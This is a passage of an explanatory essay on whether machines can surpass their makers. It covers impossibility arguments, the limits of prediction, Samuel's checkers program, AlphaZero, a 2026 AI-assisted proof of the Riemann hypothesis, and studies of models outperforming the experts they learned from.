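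Epiplexity, a proposed alternative measure, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It was tested with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off and that all change together according to a fixed rule. Three rules were run for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and language models were trained to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15 the models soon predicted perfectly, because there was little to learn. With rule 30 they made no progress, as if the last rows were random. With rule 54 they kept improving as training continued and learned a great deal of structure. The three programs are nearly identical, so the size of a program is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from its output.

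Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues bears on the idea that a model trained on human writing can learn to do only what the writers did. They take an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author of a murder mystery may choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who predicts the name before the detective reveals it has to solve the crime. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version with sequences of eight symbols. A program wrote the sequences using a table that gave the probability of each symbol following each other one. The model was given only part of the table, so to predict well it had to estimate the rest from the sequence. It learned both to use the part it had and to estimate the rest, although the program that wrote the sequences never estimated anything.

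So a model can learn a method that was not used to make its training data. The method may not be useful elsewhere, and Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee success at any particular new task.

### Whether learning a mind takes too much computation

If computation is what is missing, a sceptic can argue that making a mind would need an impossible amount of it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove this for any system that learns from human data.

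They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, in ideal circumstances. She can have as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them, with no errors. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and there is sure to be a program of the kind she is looking for. Her target is also very low. In a given situation s, let B be all the possible behaviours and Bₛ the ones a human might show. She needs a program A for which

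probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

where ε is a small margin. If people might do any of two things out of ten, random guessing is right 20% of the time, and her program has to do slightly better than that. She doesn't even have to succeed every time she tries.

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples with yes-or-no labels and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling which is true is intractable, meaning that the time needed becomes impractically long as the problem grows. Like most results of this kind, his assumes that certain famously hard problems have no fast solution, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method.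 Anyone could run it on the labelled examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and if it repeatedly failed to, the second would be. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems made in the near future will be "decoys", which look human in casual use but fail under careful testing. They also reject the claim that human-level AI is inevitable.

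Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof switches to a different kind of data halfway through. Dr Ingenia's data are supposed to record human behaviour, but the labelled examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including cryptographic patterns designed to be unlearnable. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those patterns. The theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, and computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s.

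Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though they have done so successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Photographs and human behaviour both have a lot of structure. People playing chess, for instance, follow its rules. Learning methods also have built-in biases towards some patterns, and the biases of the networks that first did well on ImageNet suited photographs.

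Arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones, may not save the proof. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, and if they write the steps down, a machine can learn from what they write. He claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that human behaviour is unlearnable. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines general intelligence by competence over a stated range of tasks, because if a machine had to do well on every possible task, a single task designed to defeat it would make it fail.

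Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive. Dr Ingenia's target is so low that, if the theorem covered human behaviour, it would be very hard to explain how ordinary language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that the problem may be manageable in simple situations and that current systems do badly in rigorous tests. That may be so, but their argument would then rest on the tests rather than the theorem. Their case against inevitability is stronger, because a lack of proof that something is impossible does not make it certain to happen.

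Even a sound version of the theorem would not establish the limit claim. The theorem is about behaving like a human, and a machine can do a task better than humans without behaving like them.

### Whether minds are too complex to model

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have a different mathematical argument. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that a machine with general intelligence equal to a human's is impossible, and that even the general intelligence of a crow is out of reach for ever. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in a second edition. It has three main steps:

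1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

They use "complex system" to mean something like the weather. Such a system changes its own make-up over time, has a supply of energy that stops it settling down, behaves differently depending on its surroundings and, like the double pendulum, magnifies small differences in its starting state. They compare a machine with general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and say that modelling the brain would take a bigger advance in mathematics than the invention of calculus.

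They say they mean "impossible" in the strict sense in which some mathematical problems have no solution. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers that they have given no such proof and have shown at most that the methods known today do not work. He also quotes a textbook they rely on, which calls complex systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

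The first step is even weaker. Rapaport says that most AI researchers want a machine that does what human thinking does, and that they do not need to copy the brain to get it. The machine does not have to be perfect either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers do not have that reliability.

Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, points out that "emulate" can mean copying a particular thing exactly or modelling how things of its kind generally behave. Forecasters cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, even if one person's mind cannot be copied exactly, it may still be possible to make another mind of the same general kind. Whether exact copying is possible matters to people who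 hope to live on as software, but an engineer who wants an intelligent machine doesn't need it.

In earlier work, Landgrebe and Smith also argued that an intelligent machine would have to cope with complex systems such as storms and stock markets. Simon replies that people cope with these only up to a point, and that their best tools for coping with hurricanes are imperfect computer models.

Rapaport and Simon have the stronger argument. Parents make new minds without a mathematical model of one, and developers train neural networks without a model of the finished network. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is more convincing about prediction, and there it may be a problem for AI developers. Simon thinks that neural networks may count as complex systems, particularly during training. If he is right, the features that make a brain hard to predict would also make the results of training hard to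 predict.

### What no general method can predict

The best-known mathematical limit on foresight is the halting problem, the problem of predicting whether a program will finish or run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for all programs and inputs.

Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P would stop if it ran on its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

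In the 1950s, the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Under Rice's theorem, no general method can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

No tool can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete the user's files. If such a tool existed, it could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P in a sealed environment, where P cannot touch the files, and then deletes them. The new program deletes the files exactly when P stops, so the tool would determine whether P stops, and no program can do that for every P.

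These theorems limit methods that must work for every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, and programmers often write software to make such proofs possible. For example, researchers have proved that the code of seL4, the small core of an operating system, meets its specification, given some assumptions about the hardware. A tool can also leave some programs undecided. If the file checker approved only programs that it could prove safe, the company would lose some harmless programs but never approve a dangerous one.

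People can prove useful things about a program that nobody understands. Suppose a neural network proposes chess moves, and a few lines of ordinary code replace any illegal proposal with a legal move. An engineer can prove from those lines that the program will never play an illegal move, whatever the network does. The proof is possible because chess has an exact definition of a legal move. To prove in a similar way that an AI system's conduct is harmless, an engineer would first need an equally exact definition of "harmless", which nobody has.

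The halting problem is about machines with unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to choose each word, so that calculation always stops. In principle one could test the model on every input up to a certain length, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs of 100 words. The practical obstacle for makers of AI systems is again the amount of computation, and the way around it is to find a proof that covers many inputs at once.

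### Predicting the result without the moves

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that people cannot foresee what will happen once there are minds greater than their own. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the point with chess. If you could predict exactly where a much better player would move, you could play just as well by making those moves. So you cannot predict all of a better player's moves, though you can still predict that the player will beat you.

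The numbers can be very lopsided. Suppose that you guess each of the better player's moves correctly half the time. Your chance of getting all the moves right in a 40-move game is about one in a trillion. Meanwhile, the Elo system for rating chess players gives the stronger player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the two ratings and a draw counts as half a point. For a difference of 800 points this is 0.99. You know almost nothing about how the game will go and almost everything about how it will end.

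This kind of prediction depends on knowing what the other player is trying to do. If a grandmaster has secretly decided to lose, or to make the game last as long as possible, their rating doesn't help predict the result. This kind of prediction also leaves out what happens along the way. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have predicted that it would make many bottles without foreseeing bankruptcy. People who train an AI system may not know exactly what it has learned to aim at, and if they don't, greater ability makes the outcome harder for them to predict.

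The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that people cannot precisely and consistently predict a smarter system's actions, even when they know its final goals. His proof resembles Yudkowsky's remark about chess. If a person could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the prediction is impossible. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such arguments, lists the unpredictability of superhuman AI but raises a question about how to define "superhuman".

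The claim can only be about predicting all of a system's actions, because some are easy to predict. If a chess program has only one legal move, anyone can predict that move. A calculator is far better at arithmetic than its owner, but the owner still knows what it will show for 7 × 8.

The proof also assumes too quickly that anyone who can predict a program's decisions must be as intelligent as the program. Someone with the program's code and a second computer can predict its move by running a copy, without understanding the move. (If the program makes random choices, the copy has to make the same ones.) Yampolskiy could fairly reply that the copy is doing the thinking. But makers can test copies before they release a system. They can only test the situations they think of, though, and the system will meet others.

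If Yampolskiy means only that people cannot predict every action of a smarter system by unaided thinking, he is probably right. But the foresight claim is about qualities, which people can often predict without predicting individual actions. The engineer with the chess filter knows the program will never play an illegal move, and anyone who has seen its rating knows it will usually win.

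## Machines that have outperformed the people who built them

In November 2017 François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, published an essay against the idea that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. One of his arguments was that a single human brain evidently cannot design an intelligence greater than itself, since none of the billions that have existed has done so. He presented this as an empirical claim, so anyone can check it against the history of machines, and one exception would refute it.

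The sheer number of failures makes the argument sound strong. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for predicting the next result from past ones, puts a figure on it. After M successes and N failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

With no successes among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, the rule gives a chance of about one in 100 billion. But it assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, and nearly all of those people lived before computers existed and never tried to build a mind. In 1902, the same calculation would have given the next person a negligible chance of flying a powered aeroplane, but the Wright brothers flew one in 1903.

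Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argued that Chollet needs a further premise, that no single agent can get much further with a problem than human civilisation has, and that the chess computer Deep Blue was already a counterexample. He also objected to inferring the limits of intelligence from the cleverest humans, since the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets was no reason to think humans could not reach the Moon.

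Chollet would not have counted Deep Blue, because he thought the AI systems of the day were extremely specialised. But he also wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and intelligence can only be understood with respect to a specific problem. If he is right, his induction has to be tested one problem at a time, so Deep Blue counts.

### A checkers program that beat its programmer

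Arthur Samuel's checkers program is an early exception, and an unusually clean one, because one man wrote it and then lost to it. He explained how it learned in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program judged a position by adding up a list of features, such as how many moves each side had available and who controlled the centre, each multiplied by a weight:

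score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not specify their weights, or even whether a feature was good or bad.

To choose a move, the program looked a few moves ahead, used its formula to score the positions it could reach, and worked backwards on the assumption that each side would pick its best option. This gave a second score for the current position. Suppose the formula alone gave a position 4 points and the look-ahead gave it 7. The formula's score was too low, so features that favoured the program in that position probably deserved more weight. The program tracked how each feature correlated with these errors and reset the weights to match. It replaced features that repeatedly proved useless with others from the reserve.

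Samuel had two copies of his program play each other. One, Alpha, adjusted its weights as it played, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha kept losing, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's formula to help it recover. Samuel also fixed the value of having more pieces than the opponent. Otherwise the program could have made its two scores agree in a useless way, such as by scoring every position as zero.

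Samuel reported that his program learned to play better than he did in "8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time". Wiener, in the lecture that became his 1960 essay, put it at 10 to 20 hours. Wiener was counting "working and indoctrination", which may explain some of the difference, but Samuel's figure is the better one because he ran the program.

Wiener noted that Samuel's program was clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, because it scored an almost empty board by the same formula as a full one. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut, but Nealey beat it in a later match. In 1966 it lost all eight games it played against two of the best players in the world. The program had surpassed Samuel, who did not play the game especially well, but not the best human players.

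### Learning Go without human games

DeepMind's Go programs went much further. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a board to surround territory, and people have studied the game for well over two thousand years. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. AlphaGo had started by learning from a large collection of human games, so a sceptic could say that its skill had come from people.

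Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had no human games to learn from. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) described it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. A neural network looks at the board and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. At the beginning the parameters are random, so both are worthless. Training then repeats this cycle:

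1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and on those that have turned out well so far. The share of the search that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess, p.
2. The program picks a move using π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules decide the winner, and the result z is +1 or −1.
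3. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that its first guess moves closer to what the search found and its estimate moves closer to what happened.

Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the quantity it reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over all the possible moves. A better network makes the search better, and a better search gives the network better targets to learn from. The rules do the job of the lock in Bigelow and Ashby's dispute about randomness, since they respond differently to good play and bad.

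After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human expert games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training, which suggests that copying people was a handicap. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves on its own and then came to prefer some that professionals did not use. But it was slow to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

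In 2018 DeepMind published results for AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. It trained a separate network for each game.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games |

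AlphaZero's nine hours of training understate the computation involved, because 5,000 specialised chips were playing the practice games at once. One chip would have needed about five years. Even so, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a chess program that experts had been refining for a decade, after about four hours.

### Whether people can learn from the machine

By Samuel's own account, his program beat him by calculating more, not by outplaying him. If AlphaZero also only calculated more, a grandmaster could learn little from it beyond individual moves. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether grandmasters could learn more than that.

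Researchers compared the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network along lines of play the chess program chose with the activity along lines it rejected. They treated each pattern that separated the two as a possible concept. They kept only those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and use in new positions, and that showed up more in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles of the same types. All four did better the second time.

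The sample was only four people, and with no comparison group, some of the improvement could have come from practice. But the four were among the best players alive and had presumably practised most of what ordinary study can teach. The most likely explanation is that the network contained chess ideas that human players had not worked out.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In chess and Go, a machine has all the rules and always gets a result at the end of the game. Mathematics has no final score, and its good problems are ones people have already failed to solve. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the most famous of these problems, which he had found working with Claude.

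The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it using a model in which each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. The hypothesis is that the true count of primes up to n never differs from the model's prediction by much more than √n. Up to a million, the model predicts about 78,627 primes and the true number is 78,498. The gap of 129 is well within √n, which is 1,000. Examples like this can't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many values of n.

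Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step, instead of a paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library of established mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

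Using different checkers matters because, as Aaronson points out, bugs in Lean's core have allowed people to prove that 0 = 1. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, assuming standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false result. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check that also covered a more general version of the hypothesis. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

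The proof is correct, but nobody could read it when it came out. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that only one of the proof's files contained any comments. Volunteers deleted everything the final theorem did not use, but this cut the code by only about 8%, and the shorter version would not compile. Alpöge had mentioned a version in ordinary language of more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

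The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon became easier to understand. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof in two editions, one of about 76,000 lines and one of about 300,000 with explanations for human readers. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the original argument into 14 components. The hard part is proving an upper limit on a weighted count of primes. Two well-understood steps then derive the hypothesis from this limit.

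Even with a map and a tidier program, mathematicians do not yet have a proof they can follow from beginning to end. Rubinstein's own 265-page guide assumes 13 statements without proof. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Wiener had warned that people might understand a machine's work only long after the machine had finished it. The delay does no obvious harm here, because a computer can check the result without anyone understanding it, but few other kinds of work can be checked this way.

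### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The Lean checkers can certify a theorem but not who found it. The main evidence for Claude's role is Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. He wrote that he had steered the work towards combining two ideas that he had seen in a simpler setting, and had found the right situation in which to try it. He said Claude increasingly took over from there, supplying technical arguments in a branch of number theory he had not mastered and a crucial suggestion about how long a certain chain of constructions should be. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote in a passage quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He also said that he did not yet understand the whole argument.

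Quanta Magazine notes that this result seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI, unlike other recent AI results. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the best individual at getting new theorems out of AI, but does not know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power.

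The Riemann hypothesis is a weaker case of a machine surpassing people by itself than the headlines suggest, because Alpöge and Claude proved it together and perhaps neither could have done so alone. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is probably a better example of a machine working without an expert's guidance. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) puts the computing cost of that solution at millions of dollars. Still, if Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof is even roughly accurate, Claude was better at a large part of the work than he was, and few people alive were better qualified to do it than him.

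### Masullo's proof

Within hours of the announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a rival draft in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Alessandro Masullo had written the draft, "all human, with no AI", and the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining it for months. They had hoped to spend another year on it. If correct, the draft would have shown that a person could also reach the result, and perhaps had done so earlier.

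Nobody has established that the proof is right. 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Masullo began the work twelve years ago and that people using AI found errors in the draft within eight hours. According to the Indian news agency IANS (2026), Vakil said the problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof. Persiflage gives little weight to AI programs' objections as such, because they often overstate the importance of errors that are easy to fix. Persiflage doubts the proof because rumours that Masullo had proved this and several other famous conjectures were already circulating in about 2017, and nothing had come of them.

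For now the draft is an unconfirmed attempt, so Claude's proof is the only finished one in what newspapers have presented as a contest between human and machine. A repaired version of the draft would be a great achievement, but Claude's proof would still be a case of a machine doing what its makers could not, because Masullo did not build Claude.

Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, because an author once had to understand a proof to produce it, but no longer does. This seems right. The machine had established that the hypothesis was true, but had not yet given people much idea why.

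### Work without an answer key

Three days before Alpöge's announcement, the research group Epoch AI published much less favourable results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and people graded the output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on an index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

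Success at Go and mathematics is weak evidence of how well a program would do work such as writing a report on a new market for an employer. No rule or proof checker can determine whether such a report identifies the important point, so the program has to judge that itself. If it overrates its first draft, it will stop revising too early.

### Whether the machine is only faster

Someone could defend the claim that people cannot create minds better than their own by arguing that these machines do nothing a person could not do with enough time. Speed did matter in training. A professional who played three games of Go a day would need about 4,500 years to play as many as AlphaGo Zero played in three days.

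But speed does not explain how well these programs play once trained. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero judged them better and easily won their match. Silver and colleagues also had AlphaGo Zero's network play Go without look-ahead, choosing each move without examining the moves that might follow. Even then, it was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

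A person with unlimited time could carry out every step of AlphaZero's program with pencil and paper, and in that sense do whatever it does. The same is true of any program, however brilliant, so this cannot show that AlphaZero is merely fast. The person would also arrive at a good move without knowing why it was good.

So machines have beaten their makers in accuracy as well as speed. The Riemann hypothesis is a less clear case. If Masullo repairs his proof, he will have shown that a person can solve the problem in about twelve years, and the advantage of Claude and Alpöge, who took under six weeks, will look more like a matter of speed. If he can't, nobody knows how long people would have needed without AI, or whether they would have solved it at all.

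### Whether the machine is better only in narrow fields

Samuel's program could only play checkers, and AlphaGo Zero's network would be useless for chess. A sceptic can fairly say that a mind is more than a collection of narrow skills, and that a machine that beats its makers at one game is not a better mind than theirs.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree. One way to predict the tosses of an unfamiliar coin is to always give heads a 73% chance, which is excellent for one particular coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule adjusts to any bias after a few hundred tosses, but it keeps giving heads about a 50% chance even when the coin alternates between heads and tails. A person quickly notices the alternation. Each predictor handles more real-world patterns than the one before, so it makes sense to call it more general, although none can predict everything.

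Machines have become much more general. Samuel's method learned one game, and AlphaZero's learned three but needed a new network for each. A language model uses the same network for mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably their most difficult mental work. He compares it to Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be superb.

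Even so, the objection is strong against the larger claims, and these machines have not refuted the limit claim as it applies to wisdom or all-round ability. They are better than people at particular tasks, including some that people used to regard as the height of human thought. But none of their victories shows that a machine is better at most of the tasks people do. Nor do they show that it is wiser than its makers, since people chose the problems and decided that they were worth solving.

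### Whether the credit belongs to humanity

Chollet thought that civilisation as a whole, rather than any individual, would create minds greater than a human one, using books, computers and science built up over thousands of years. On this view, when a machine beats an engineer, it does so by drawing on the work of the rest of humanity.

The Riemann proof shows how much a machine can draw on earlier human work. Jay reports that the final argument uses only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds tools for that argument, many of them established mathematical theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which states that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, wrote that OpenAI's model used some highly non-trivial human mathematics to disprove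 a conjecture in geometry, but that nobody had credited the solution itself to a human and he did not think they should. Quanta Magazine quotes both the declaration and Gowers.

Gowers is right to separate the question of who deserves credit for a proof, which is partly about fairness, from the question of whether the machine can do something its makers can't. Human mathematicians learn from the same earlier work, and nobody says that Riemann's work belongs to his teachers. Finding out where the machine's ability came from doesn't change whether it has that ability.

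AlphaGo Zero is a harder case for Chollet because the only human knowledge of Go it started with was the rules. People supplied the learning method and the chips, but in three days the program surpassed the Go strategy people had developed over two thousand years. Yudkowsky makes this point and adds that civilisation also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since it had no one else to learn from.

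Chollet's sentence about a single brain may still be literally true, since even Samuel, who came closest to making his machine alone, used a computer that hundreds of other people had designed and built. But no one has built an airliner alone either, and we can't infer from that how fast or how high an airliner can fly.

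## Experiments in which a learner surpasses its teachers

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, so no human teacher's skill limited its own. The claim that a learner cannot surpass its teachers sounds much more plausible for language models, which begin by imitating people. For example, a perfect imitator of mediocre chess players should play mediocre chess.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when this reasoning fails. They speak of transcendence when a model scores higher than every one of the experts whose data it learned from:

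R(model) > the largest of R(expert 1), …, R(expert k)

Here R is the average score on some test, and an "expert" is anyone, however weak, who supplied data. The model has to beat the best expert, not just the typical one.

### Why perfect imitation cannot beat the best expert

Zhang and colleagues first prove a result that favours the sceptic. They assume that each question goes to one of the k experts at random, and that the model has unlimited data and learns it perfectly. The model then gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. If it answers by sampling, which means drawing an answer at random according to those probabilities, its expected score is the average of theirs:

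R(model) = (R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)) / k

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the model never beats the best expert.

Developers can change how a model answers by setting a number called the temperature, T, which replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. Near zero, the model almost always gives the most probable answer.

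Suppose two chess players face the same position, and each finds the right move only 40% of the time. Otherwise the first player blunders with a knight and the second blunders with a rook. A model trained to imitate both players averages their probabilities, giving 40% to the right move and 30% to each blunder. If it samples at a temperature of 1, it is right 40% of the time, the same as its teachers. At a temperature of 0.1 it is right about 90% of the time, and near zero it is almost always right.

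This works only because the players make different mistakes. If both blundered with the knight, that blunder would have a probability of 60%, and a low temperature would make the model wrong almost every time.

### Eleven judges

A low temperature works like a vote among the experts. Take eleven judges who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and whose errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

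Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 0.75

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of eleven. The panel is right about 75% of the time, though none of its members does better than 60%. With 101 such judges, the figure would be about 98%.

If the judges share all their errors, perhaps because they learned from the same bad textbook, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Voting can even reduce accuracy. When eleven independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 25% of the time.

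### A chess model that outplayed its sources

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human games from the website Lichess. They trained three small language models, each with 50 million parameters. One trained on games by players rated up to 1000, one on games by players rated up to 1300, and one on games by players rated up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without access to a board or the rules. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

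At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, though in one place the paper gives a rating nearer 1450 for the model trained on the weakest players. Even 1450 is 450 points above the best players in that model's data, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.93 under the Elo formula. Both models surpassed their sources only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. The third model did not surpass its sources.

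Much of the gain came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably well until they make one blunder, and a vote among many players removes blunders that only a few would make.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because its data were less diverse. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in the games of players rated up to 1500. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors, presumably because many players share the mistakes that remain at that level. With only three models, other explanations are possible.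 For example, a network this small that is never given the board position may be unable to play much above 1500, whoever it learns from.

They also point out that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert can't. Their result refutes the simple argument that an imitator can't beat the people it imitates, but it doesn't explain how AlphaZero found ideas that grandmasters had to study.

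### Three ways to surpass a group of teachers

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of errors denoising, and they add two other ways a learner can surpass its teachers, selection and generalization. To know exactly what each teacher knew, they built a fictional world from a network of real facts about people, countries, occupations and so on. They replaced the real names with fictional ones so that no model could have already learned the facts. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about this world. When an expert did not know a fact, the sentence named something plausible but wrong, such as the wrong country.

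To test denoising, Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on the writing of 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts. The model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. This was possible because each question had many possible wrong answers, so about 20 experts agreed on the right answer while the other 80 gave different wrong ones. It would not work with yes-or-no questions, where all 80 would give the same wrong answer. At a temperature of 1, where the model picks answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, it did little better than a single expert.

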